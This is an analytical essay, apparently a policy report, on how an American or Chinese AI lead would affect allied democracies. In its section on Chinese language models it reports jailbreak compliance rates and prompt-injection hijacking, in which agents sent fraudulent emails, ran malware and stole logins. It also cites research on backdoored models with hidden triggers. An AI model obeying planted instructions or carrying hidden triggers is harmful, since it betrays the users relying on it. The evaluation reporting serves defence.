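The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination", as Forethought quotes him. The usual argument that AI could produce such an advantage is that using AI to speed up AI research would turn a small lead into a large one. On this argument, the leader's systems could eventually break into any rival's networks or design weapons that nobody could counter. The leader could then prevent even a rival only a year behind from ever reaching the same level.

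If this is right, access to the best AI would come to matter more than population, territory or alliances. There might still be no winner, because a country that saw itself falling behind might attack while it still could, or the leader might lose control of its own systems. Even if the leader succeeded, its allies would have no means of resisting anything it later did to them. The argument also depends heavily on AI progress continuing until AI can automate AI research. If progress stalls before then, much more ordinary factors will decide who has power.

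Forethought points out that a country could also gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. The country might then make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Forethought treats all this as speculative, and in its 2025 essay it is unsure whether any country would make the effort required. In a later essay on middle powers, it is more confident and expects American dominance unless those countries act.

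### The case against it

The most serious economic objection is that copying is easier than inventing. Forethought gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model that does better when it has more computing time to reason before it answers. OpenAI's announcement included a graph of this effect, which alone made similar systems much easier to build. Foreign buyers can also take a robot apart to see how it works, and foreign developers can train their own model on the outputs of one they rent. To stop this copying, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies badly want to make. Forethought concludes that one country could probably outgrow the world only through a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

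A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that automated research would be harder to steal. No human researchers would know the important secrets, so foreign spies would have nobody to recruit, and AI systems might be easier to keep from leaking than a whole industry of people. This seems a good answer for laboratory secrets. But automating research does little to stop rivals from copying products, and a country that sells no products gives up much of the growth it hoped for.

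Physical limits also slow a leader down. Clancy and Naugle model AI as a source of national power that needs chips, electricity, water and skilled people. A shortage of any one can hold back the rest, so a country with plenty of chips may still wait years for power stations. Clancy and Naugle therefore expect AI capability to grow quickly at first and then level off. Their model has no numbers yet, so they can't yet use it to predict when growth would level off, and AI might itself find ways to use scarce inputs better.

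Chipmaking is an especially hard limit to overcome because no country can do all of it alone. Forethought describes a scenario in which a sudden end to trade temporarily cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. It adds that a leader with more than half of world output might accept this loss, because an economy that doubled every year would soon recover. Suppliers such as the Netherlands and Japan therefore have the most influence before growth becomes that fast.

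Fearon's main argument in Kreps and colleagues is that a country leading in AI could escape a nuclear-armed rival's retaliation only with a first strike that destroyed all of the rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at the same moment, in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse in full. If a strike had 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37 per cent. Real plans have backups, so this figure only shows how small risks add up. The rival could also add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because the rival could smuggle in a bomb.

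Fearon offers North Korea as evidence that a much weaker state can be safe from invasion. It has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous to attempt. If he is right, AI will not allow America or China to conquer the other. This is less comforting for most allies, because they have no nuclear weapons of their own. Britain and France do, but Japan, South Korea, Germany and Australia depend on America's promise to protect them, and Fearon expects military AI to matter more against countries without nuclear weapons. Even nuclear weapons would not help a country that lost access to a model, since no sensible government would threaten nuclear war over that.

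There is also some doubt about who would get the money. The later Forethought essay points out that AI creates value only when combined with things like factories, expert knowledge and established brands, most of which are outside the United States. The makers of general-purpose technologies have often kept only a small part of the gains. In the 2025 essay's example, American AI shows workers in a German factory how to build better robots. If several AI companies compete for the contract, the German firm might keep most of the gain, but a single supplier could charge a monopoly price and take most of it. How much users keep therefore depends on continued competition among frontier AI companies, which American export restrictions would weaken.

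A lead of six to eight months seems unlikely to give a country a decisive advantage unless AI research speeds up greatly and the leader keeps the results to itself. It is much more plausible that the leader could gain power by refusing other countries access to its AI, since this requires only a model somewhat better than the alternatives and users who cannot quickly do without it.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

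An allied government would prepare differently for each of these, so it should look for signs of which one is happening. For cyber capability, it can compare how long its own agencies take to patch software flaws with how long it takes before open-weight models can exploit them. If patching takes longer, its systems will be vulnerable to attack first by the country that leads in AI and then by anyone with an open-weight model.

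A growing gap between American and Chinese models could mean that AI is speeding up AI research or, more simply, that chip controls are working. The best check is whether American and European developers that can buy all the chips they want also fall steadily further behind the leading company, since chip controls could not explain that. Longer delays between finishing a model and selling it would be another sign that AI is speeding up research, since a company might be using its best system for research first.

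Faster growth would appear in national accounts, though probably late. One year of high American growth would prove little, because a boom in building data centres could cause it. Several years in which America grew much faster than its trading partners would be stronger evidence. Profits would help show who was gaining. If manufacturers in Germany and Japan earned more while the price of using AI models fell, users would be keeping much of the value.

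Evidence of the power to refuse access would include allied governments dropping laws or changing policies after warnings about supply, and models regularly reaching foreign customers later than American ones. Leicht also suggests watching the supply of computing power, because substitutes become easier to run as chips from other makers become plentiful. A government can test its own dependence by switching off a foreign model in one agency for a week and recording which work stops.

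## The case for an American lead

Most people who want America to lead in AI accept that a lead would give Washington power over its allies as well as over China. They argue that someone is going to hold this power and that America is the safest holder available. To persuade an ally, the argument needs five premises:

1. Some country will lead in AI.
2. The lead will bring great power over other countries.
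3. A democracy uses such power with more restraint than a one-party state.
4. America's interests overlap with those of its allies.
5. A clear lead leaves time to make AI safe.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the usual argument for racing appeals to America's national self-interest. It applies to allies only with the added premises about restraint and shared interests. Most allied decisions affect only the size of an American lead, and the premise about safety gives the most direct reason to prefer a large one.

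### Four versions of the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, coined the term "AGI realism". *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) sets out its three tenets: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and America must take the dangers seriously enough to survive them. He expects superintelligence by 2030 and thinks the American government will have to take charge of building it, as it did with the atomic bomb. He proposes that Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members pool their resources with America in a close pact. Other countries would agree not to build superintelligence in return for its peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would use it to attack them.

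Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a coalition of democracies rather than a government takeover, an approach he calls the "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition would secure the chip supply chain, build AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use its military superiority as leverage and offer a share in AI's benefits to any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by giving up the contest. The offer is generous, but a government that wanted benefits such as new medicines would have to support the coalition's foreign policy.

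Anthropic's May 2026 paper is more specific. In its first scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, the world economy runs on American AI, and Chinese companies compete for customers only in a few autocracies. In the introduction, Anthropic warns that Chinese companies might overtake America in the second scenario. In the full description of that scenario, however, Chinese models are still a few months behind and spread through cheap data centres abroad, so the paper mostly compares a large American lead with a narrow one. It leaves out the case that should worry allies most, in which America uses a large lead against them. The following month, Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

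The Trump administration reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 declares a race for "global dominance" in AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, several officials doubt that AGI is near, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea a distraction. For David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, winning meant that the world would run on American rather than Chinese technology, so the administration is keener than Aschenbrenner to sell AI abroad. The plan offers American chips, models and standards to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. It also proposes tariffs and export rules to pressure allies that sell China products America will not. Using a lead to gain time for safety plays little part in the plan.

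### Is there a race to win?

The case for an American lead depends on the claim that a hostile state will get ahead if America does not hurry. That is a stronger claim than saying some country will probably be ahead as long as more than one builds AI. Aschenbrenner expects the Chinese Communist Party to make an extraordinary effort once it understands what AGI would mean. He thinks China could build power stations faster than America and steal any methods it lacked.

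There is little sign yet of a state programme on that scale. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring paths towards AGI, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba say they want AGI, but their companies invest far less than American ones.

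A rival can overtake a leader that stops, even without a national AGI programme. If America paused for eight months and Chinese developers kept up their present pace, they would roughly catch up. But part of that pace comes from copying American models, so an American pause would probably slow them too. The danger of falling behind seems real enough to rule out a long pause by America alone, but it does not mean that America must go as fast as it can.

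A mistaken belief in a race could also do harm. America built the atomic bomb largely for fear of a German one, but Germany turned out to be nowhere near having it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a similar mistake about AI could push leaders into taking catastrophic risks, and notes evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to start if belief in a race spreads.

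The two governments could also agree on limits. Aschenbrenner calls this fanciful because, if a few months' lead could decide everything, each side would be too tempted to cheat. His objection is weaker if the advantage soon fades, because each side then gains less by cheating and an agreement is easier to keep.

### How companies promoted the race

American fears of losing to China took hold in 2017, when Beijing published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer describes how technology companies then used those fears. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in public money. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind. In 2024 a website funded by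 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed a California bill on AI safety testing would let China take the lead. OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including to argue for looser copyright rules on training data.

An AI executive who sincerely believes that AGI is close, and that the Communist Party would misuse it, ought to say so even if saying so is profitable. Anthropic has also supported regulation, which weakens the charge that it invokes China to escape it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and for a government power to block their release, on the model of aircraft safety. His company has backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. It would still gain from tighter limits on its Chinese competitors, and large companies can usually afford the cost of regulation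 better than small ones.

The companies also disagree about what beating China requires. Anthropic wants America to keep its best chips from China, while Nvidia says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. An ally that hears a policy defended as a way to beat China therefore still has to ask whether it would work. (Transformer has its own connections here: its main funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.)

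The threat may be real even if people profit from warning about it, and the best measurements of the gap come from government testers and independent researchers. But the profit motive gives allies a reason to get their estimates of Chinese progress from sources with no commercial interest in the answer.

### Why a realist ally might fear an American lead

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Aschenbrenner for the strongest form of the claim that AI brings great power, in which the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage. Aschenbrenner compares the effect to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead, and the Iraqi side at least 20,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because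 AI would compress decades of military research into that time.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines one country's military owning the equivalent of a nation of geniuses in a data centre while other countries have nothing comparable. The result, he writes, would resemble a war between humans and mice. He has China mainly in mind, but other countries would be just as outmatched if the data centre were American. If he is right, a realist ally has good reason to fear an American lead too.

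Realists say America must seek power because it can never be sure what China intends. By the same reasoning, Japan or Germany can never be sure what America will intend in ten years. Kenneth Waltz, the most influential realist of the late twentieth century, argued that unbalanced power makes weaker states uneasy whoever holds it. The realist reasoning that leads Washington to want an overwhelming lead therefore gives its allies a reason to prevent one. To welcome such a lead, an ally would need a reason from outside realism to trust America.

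Some realists would reply that states fear threats more than strength. Stephen Walt, who developed this view in the 1980s, used it to explain why Western Europe and Japan sided with the stronger superpower in the Cold War. The Soviet army was close and seemed hostile, while America was an ocean away. Poland and Taiwan can still reason this way about nearby armies. But distance is less reassuring when the threat is a cyberattack or losing access to an AI model. A realist ally could sensibly help America stay ahead of China while keeping control of something America needs, such as a chokepoint in chipmaking. It would have much less reason to help America end that dependence.

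### Do democracies use power with restraint?

Aschenbrenner argues that American institutions are a reason to trust the United States with a lead in AI. The American military could already seize power at home, he says, but courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained it. The Chinese government faces no independent courts or competitive national elections. Amodei adds that even dictators have needed people to carry out their orders, and that AI could remove this limit on their power.

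He applies the warning to democracies as well. AI tools need few operators, so a government could use them without the cooperation of officials who might object, and he thinks some democracies' safeguards are already eroding. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, argues that he is still too generous to democracies. It calls his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic and points to Trump's use of force abroad.

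The magazine's complaint is partly fair, because checks on power at home do not automatically protect foreigners. The United States helped overthrow elected governments in Iran and Guatemala in the 1950s. Allied democracies have much better grounds for confidence, since established democracies have almost never gone to war with one another. But the United States has coerced even its closest ally. When Britain invaded Egypt in 1956 to regain the Suez Canal, Washington blocked financial help for the pound until Britain agreed to withdraw. Many people think Washington was right, but Britain had little choice. The premise seems true as a comparison with China, but much weaker as a prediction of how an ally would fare.

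### The bargain after 1945

Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) gives the best answer to the realist fear, using history to explain why a country that has just won a great war would limit its own power. Weaker states may resist the winner because they worry it will dominate or desert them. The winner can reassure them by joining institutions whose rules bind it too. It gets its way less often at first, but others cooperate more willingly, and the rules may still serve it after its strength declines. The weaker states get predictable treatment and a place to object. Ikenberry thinks democracies can make this bargain more convincingly, because foreign governments can follow their debates and lobby their legislatures, and because one leader cannot easily undo a treaty.

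The record broadly supports him. After 1945 America had by far the largest economy and, until 1949, the only atomic bombs, yet it tied itself to NATO and to shared monetary rules. NATO has grown from 16 members to 32 since the Soviet Union collapsed, although Waltz expected it to fade. That growth is hard to explain if allies mainly feared American strength. America did have lapses, some of them large. In 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold without consulting the allies, which broke the central rule of a monetary system that America had designed.

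An AGI lead could weaken each part of the bargain. A country that expected its superiority to last would have less reason to accept rules as insurance against decline. If its machines replaced foreign workers, soldiers and suppliers, it would have less need for other countries' willing cooperation. Allies would also see less of its decision-making, because companies and secret government programmes would make many of the important decisions quickly. For now, America's need for Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment restrains it.

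The institutions that could restrain America barely exist in AI. Pax Silica is non-binding. NATO's treaty commits members to help one another against armed attack, but it gives no ally a right to use an American model. When Washington cut off access to Mythos, the partner governments had no agreed procedure for objecting. Ikenberry himself was warning by 2017 that America had begun to undermine the order it built. The restraints he describes are still useful in defence, where treaties, commands and decades of habit support them, but allies cannot yet rely on them in AI.

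### From "democracies" to "America"

Writers in this debate often argue for a lead by democracies but describe an American one. Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies, but he also wants America to control the core infrastructure and host the computing clusters worth trillions of dollars. Anthropic writes throughout about a lead for democracies, yet in its favourable scenario every company at the frontier is "based in the US".

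This forecast is reasonable, since no other democracy has a company that matches the American leaders. But a coalition's strongest member does not have the coalition's virtues on its own. Several governments with a real say can stop one another from abusing power. If one government owns the systems and the others supply parts and customers, those other governments can only complain or withhold the parts.

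The Quebec Agreement of 1943, Aschenbrenner's model for the inner circle, shows how easily an ally can lose its say. In it, Roosevelt and Churchill promised to pool their work on the atomic bomb, never to use it against each other, and to use it against others only by mutual consent. Aschenbrenner expects a similar pact to provide checks and balances. But the agreement also let the American president set the terms on which Britain would benefit commercially. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members did not know the agreement existed, passed a law that largely ended the sharing of atomic secrets. Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948. Close nuclear cooperation resumed only in 1958, by which time Britain had tested its own atomic and hydrogen bombs.

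A lead that belonged to democracies as a group would need joint control from the start. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* considers a project that several democratic governments, including the American one, would sponsor and meaningfully oversee. It recommends working out the details now in case an event suddenly makes the project politically possible. At present, the American government shows little interest in sharing control.

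How much an American lead would help allied democracies depends on how far their interests overlap with America's. Both want to prevent China from dominating Asia and to keep sea lanes open. The White House's National Security Strategy of December 2025 makes deterring a war over Taiwan a priority and calls Europe vital to the United States. It also says that America wants its technology and standards, particularly in AI, to drive the world forward.

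The strategy is openly hostile to Europe's current internal policies. It warns of "civilizational erasure", which it blames on migration, censorship and European institutions, among other things. It questions whether some European countries will remain reliable allies, urges Europe to give up regulation it considers suffocating, and favours cultivating resistance within European countries to their current course. Its defenders could say that it is meant to strengthen Europe, and parts of it do call for a stronger Europe. But a European government that relies on American AI would be relying on an administration that wants to change European politics. American and allied interests seem to overlap strongly on safety from attack but only weakly on an ally's freedom to make its own laws.

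### Time for safety

Aschenbrenner argues that a leader with a two-year advantage could slow down at a dangerous moment, but that a two-month advantage would leave no margin to do so. He suggests, for example, a six-month delay to check that people could control the new systems. That would use up at least three quarters of America's present lead of six to eight months, but only a quarter to a half of the 12-to-24-month lead in Anthropic's favourable scenario. Allies that fear accidents therefore have a serious reason to want a larger American lead.

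A long lead over China would give American companies time to work on safety, but they would have no reason to stop racing one another unless some rule required it. This problem is one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting a single government project. Amodei would address it with compulsory testing and the power to block a release. The Action Plan mainly calls for removing regulation, though Amodei credits a later executive order with moving towards a larger government role.

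In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against uncontrolled AI, rejects the whole strategy as contrary to America's own security. He thinks a race to AGI would probably end with nobody in control of it, in which case the winner's nationality would not matter. His conclusion depends on how hard AGI is to control. A lead could be very valuable if a few extra months would solve the problem, but if solving it takes decades, even a two-year lead would be far too short, and only an agreement to stop would help.

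Aschenbrenner wants an eventual agreement with China. Once America was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share in the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on dangerous AI. But the larger America's lead, the more easily it could break that promise later, and China's leaders would know this. Countries outside the inner circle would have the same doubt about America's promise not to attack them. A smaller lead, or a real share for others in controlling the systems, would make such promises easier to believe. But a smaller lead would also leave America less time to deal with an emergency alone, and shared control would leave it less freedom to do so.

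## What a Chinese lead would mean for allied democracies

Much of the support for an American lead in AI comes from fear of a Chinese one. That fear tends to combine three questions: how the Chinese government uses AI on its own people, how Chinese AI affects the countries that buy it, and whether Beijing would use a lead to coerce or remake democracies. The answers could differ, because a government could be harsh at home and still sell harmless software, or sell good software and still threaten to withhold it. Researchers have good evidence on repression inside China and some on exports. China has never led in AI, so the best guide to how it would use a lead is how it uses the economic power it already has.

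### Repression at home

Police in the western region of Xinjiang have combined data from cameras, checkpoints and phones into one system that picks out Uyghurs and other Muslims for questioning or detention. The best evidence for the rest of China comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They matched local governments' purchases of facial recognition with reports of protests and other unrest, and found that police bought more of the technology after unrest.

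The study used weather to test whether facial recognition worked, because weather affects how likely people are to protest and the police can't control it. The same protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition, which suggests that the technology itself helped to suppress protest.

The companies gained too, because a firm that won a police contract could get access to government data, such as video from street cameras, and train its algorithms on it. Such firms went on to develop more products, including commercial ones, and became more likely to export. In this case, repression funded innovation, which people often expect dictatorship to stifle. The advantage may not extend far into frontier AI, since those models learn mainly from text and code, and the police have no special supply of either.

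The Communist Party's use of AI against its own citizens is a fair reason to distrust it with more powerful systems. This record is weaker evidence about its foreign policy, because a government may care much less about controlling people abroad than at home.

### Surveillance exports

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), built a database of 1,636 surveillance deals made between 2008 and 2021. They started with a bibliography from the Carnegie Endowment, looked for more deals in surveillance companies' websites and press coverage, and had a person check the results. The database omits sales that nobody announced. Among the hundred largest economies, China made 238 deals with 83 countries and the United States made 211 deals with 57.

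To allow for China's greater overall trade with autocracies, Beraja and colleagues compared its exports of surveillance AI with its exports of other advanced goods, such as robots. Relative to those goods, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to an established democracy. Chinese foreign aid did not explain the difference, and American exports showed no such pattern.

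The timing of the purchases is more troubling. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large swing, the chance that the country bought Chinese surveillance AI that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. There was no similar rise in the years just before or after, or in purchases of other advanced Chinese goods. Elections also became less fair in countries that bought more during unrest. The economists think a government tightening its control may buy cameras and weaken elections as part of the same effort, and they do not claim that the cameras caused the decline.

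Their results on American exports support that reading. When autocracies and weak democracies bought American surveillance AI during unrest, their elections got worse by a similar amount, though the estimate is less certain. The buyer's intentions seem to matter more than the seller's nationality. Allies sell this technology too. Germany came second in a narrower count of "smart city" systems, with 124 deals to China's 158. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) want regulation that lets facial recognition spread without helping governments become more autocratic, and such rules would have to cover German exporters as well as Chinese ones.

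The economists also found that only 1 of 21 heavy importers became a full democracy, compared with 5 of 23 light importers. This difference could be due to chance. If the six transitions had fallen at random among the 44 countries, the heavy importers would have had one or none about one time in nine.

Established democracies, by contrast, did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI when unrest rose, and the economists found no decline in their elections when they did buy it. This is probably because courts, newspapers and opposition parties limit what a government can do with a camera, whoever made it. So the harm in weak democracies is poor evidence that Chinese technology would damage Denmark or Canada.

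But the reassuring result comes from 45 countries and measures elections, so it could miss police tracking journalists or minorities. Those countries could also choose among Chinese, American and European suppliers, and a country under a large Chinese lead might not have that choice. Also, not every ally is an established democracy. Turkey belongs to NATO but falls well below the study's dividing line.

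### Chinese language models

Most offices in allied countries are more likely to use a Chinese language model than a Chinese AI camera. In September 2025 CAISI, a testing centre within the American agency NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

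Hijacking endangers the user, whereas jailbreaking mostly endangers other people, since the user is the one asking for help with a crime. In a hijacking attack, someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a job, such as an email, and the agent follows them. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on frontier American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole login details, which should worry a hospital choosing software much more than propaganda.

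CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that, on questions chosen to be politically sensitive, one DeepSeek model followed such narratives in only 5 per cent of its answers in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for American models.

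The evaluation also had a political purpose. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". If he is right, his warning applies equally to an ally that relies on American AI. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objects that CAISI did not test other open models such as Meta's Llama, though CAISI did include one American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, among the four. Hartford also argues that DeepSeek had simply spent less on safety training. That is plausible, but users would still risk having an agent send out their passwords. Hartford is more persuasive in arguing that a model trained on Chinese data under Chinese law will reflect Chinese views, and that this isn't a security flaw.

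These models are now old, but weak safeguards seem to have persisted in at least one leading Chinese model. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. They had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability, so their results do not show how much Kimi K3 and the American models differ in refusals.

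### What a user can remove

Chinese rules require AI services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values", so developers have a legal reason to censor. They seem to censor mainly in Chinese. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, first published in December 2025, covers an earlier model from Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3. The model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points when the testers asked in Chinese, 7 per cent when they asked in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. (CAISI used a larger set of questions than it had for DeepSeek, so the figures for the two are not comparable.) A ministry in Madrid that tested the model only in Spanish would see almost no sign of the censorship that a school in Taipei might often meet when using it in Chinese.

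Downloading a Chinese model avoids some of the problems with using it online. DeepSeek's own app sends users' questions to servers in China, which is one reason Italy's data protection authority ordered the app blocked in January 2025 and Australia banned it from government devices a few days later. A company that runs the downloaded model on its own machines can keep its data there. It also avoids any filter the developer applies to its online service, but the model still has the behavior it learned in training.

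Retraining can change many of those habits. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it retrained on about 40,000 prompts, many of them on topics that Beijing censors. In Perplexity's own tests, the new version answered questions on such topics freely and reasoned as well as before. But in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that a smaller version of R1 1776 began refusing again, along Communist Party lines, after they compressed it to use less memory. The retraining had apparently hidden some of the censorship without removing it.

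A deliberately hidden behaviour would be harder to find. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a model could be trained to write unsafe code only in response to a certain trigger, and that ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can't easily test for the behaviour. That is a reason to keep Chinese models out of weapons and power grids, even without evidence that a Chinese developer has hidden anything in one. *Hawkish AI?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that national security organisations keep testing the language models they use and retrain them with expert help. The same precautions would probably be excessive for summarising public documents.

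None of these remedies would be available if China's best models were closed.

### China's present offer

Chinese AI is attractive for now, mainly because the open-weight models are free and hard to withdraw. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025.

Beijing's diplomatic offer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more soon followed. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese technical standards, lists all 37. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Vietnam and Iran, with Serbia, Belarus and Georgia from Europe. The list includes no NATO or EU members,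 nor does it include Japan, South Korea, Australia or Taiwan.

WAICO's membership terms are light. A council of members makes decisions and a secretariat carries them out. SESEC reports that any state can join, though China does not recognise Taiwan as a state. The organisation plans to train people, match AI suppliers with customers and support the UN's work on AI. Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, an average of 1,000 a year across the developing world, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). WAICO says it will make AI services easier to get, but this falls well short of a right to use any particular model. Iran seems to want more. Its delegate at the first WAICO summit called for every country to have fair and affordable access to computing power and models, according to Tehran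 Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

WAICO has some appeal beyond China's friends. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report from Chinese state media, quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, as telling the conference that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI. Many allied governments would agree with him, but they may doubt that an organisation based in Shanghai is the remedy. SESEC leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese standards in practice.

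Rich democracies also need little of what WAICO provides, but Beijing has invited them to join. In October it asked the European Commission, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which cites the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. The Commission had already signed up to Pax Silica for the whole EU. According to Ludovika, a Hungarian publication, the EU's AI law is unlikely to fit with WAICO's approach.

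Kazakhstan has joined both groupings. ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) reported that the country's AI minister joined Pax Silica in Washington three weeks before signing the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Kazakhstan's government also has a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data center valley". The State Department's warning against rival initiatives seems to leave little room for joining both. Allies can deal with Beijing more easily through separate talks. Days after signing a Pax Silica declaration in November, Australia agreed to a separate dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, as The Standard noted.

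Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by ABC News, points out that Beijing has to court third countries because Washington already has a network of allies. China's generosity therefore partly reflects being behind, so its current terms are weak evidence of what it would offer if it led.

### How China has used economic pressure

In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. Over the following months China put duties of about 80 per cent on Australian barley and up to 218 per cent on wine, and stopped or obstructed imports of coal, lobster, timber and other goods. These exports had earned Australia roughly A$20 billion a year. Wine growers suffered badly because they could not find other buyers for that much expensive red wine. But barley and coal exporters soon found other buyers, and China went on buying Australian iron ore, which it could not easily replace.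 The restrictions hurt China too, and in 2021 it ran short of power while Australian coal sat unloaded in its ports. Australia kept its ban on the Chinese company Huawei in 5G phone networks and signed a submarine pact with America and Britain. China removed most of the barriers in 2023 and 2024, although Australia had not changed its main policies.

Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius in 2021 under the name "Taiwanese", which Beijing considers a step towards recognising Taiwan as a state. Lithuanian goods could then no longer clear Chinese customs. This alone did little damage, because China took only about 1 per cent of Lithuania's exports. Beijing then pressed foreign companies, including German ones, to drop Lithuanian parts from goods bound for China. The threat frightened Lithuania's business partners, and within two months its president called the name a mistake, though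 the government kept it. The EU took the case to the World Trade Organization but later let it lapse. In 2023 it passed a law allowing it to answer economic coercion with trade restrictions.

Rare earths worked much better as leverage. China refines about nine tenths of the world's supply, and in April 2025 it answered American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of these metals and the magnets that contain them. By May its magnet exports had fallen by about three quarters from a year earlier. The licences applied to every country, not just America, and car factories in Europe and Japan also had to halt some production. In October China announced much wider controls, covering even some goods made abroad with traces of Chinese rare earths. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, China suspended the wider controls for a year. America lowered a tariff and suspended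 a rule, also for a year, that extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

In these cases, pressure worked better when the goods were harder to replace. It also hurt Beijing later, because each use sent customers looking for other suppliers. The rare-earth controls of 2025 helped persuade governments to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere, and Pax Silica began that December. These replacements take years to build, though, so they can't relieve an immediate shortage.

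AI could resemble barley or rare earths, depending on the alternatives. If a Chinese lead were narrow, an ally that lost access could switch to an American model or keep running an open-weight one. If the lead were large and the best Chinese models were closed, Beijing could disrupt an ally's banks and laboratories as it disrupted its car factories. Under an American lead, Beijing controls many refined minerals and Washington controls the best models, so an ally in a quarrel with one may get some help from the other. A large Chinese lead would give Beijing control of both. But Beijing controls those minerals whoever leads in AI, so that part of the danger would not result from losing the AI race.

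### What Beijing wants

Some scholars think the Communist Party mainly wants to be left alone. *A World Safe for Autocracy?* (Weiss, 2019) argues that Beijing tries to make the world safe for its own rule and has no general plan to spread its system. *What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) examines about 12,000 Chinese articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches. It concludes that China's aims are limited and long-standing, and that its leaders care most about stability at home, sovereignty and territory. If these scholars are right, a Chinese lead should worry most allies less than American officials suggest.

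In *The Long Game*, Doshi (2021) also worked from Chinese sources but reached a darker view. He argues that since the end of the Cold War, Beijing has followed a strategy to displace American power, first in Asia and then globally. Public speeches may hide ambitions, which is a problem for Kang et al., but talk of greatness in party documents may also be mostly boasting.

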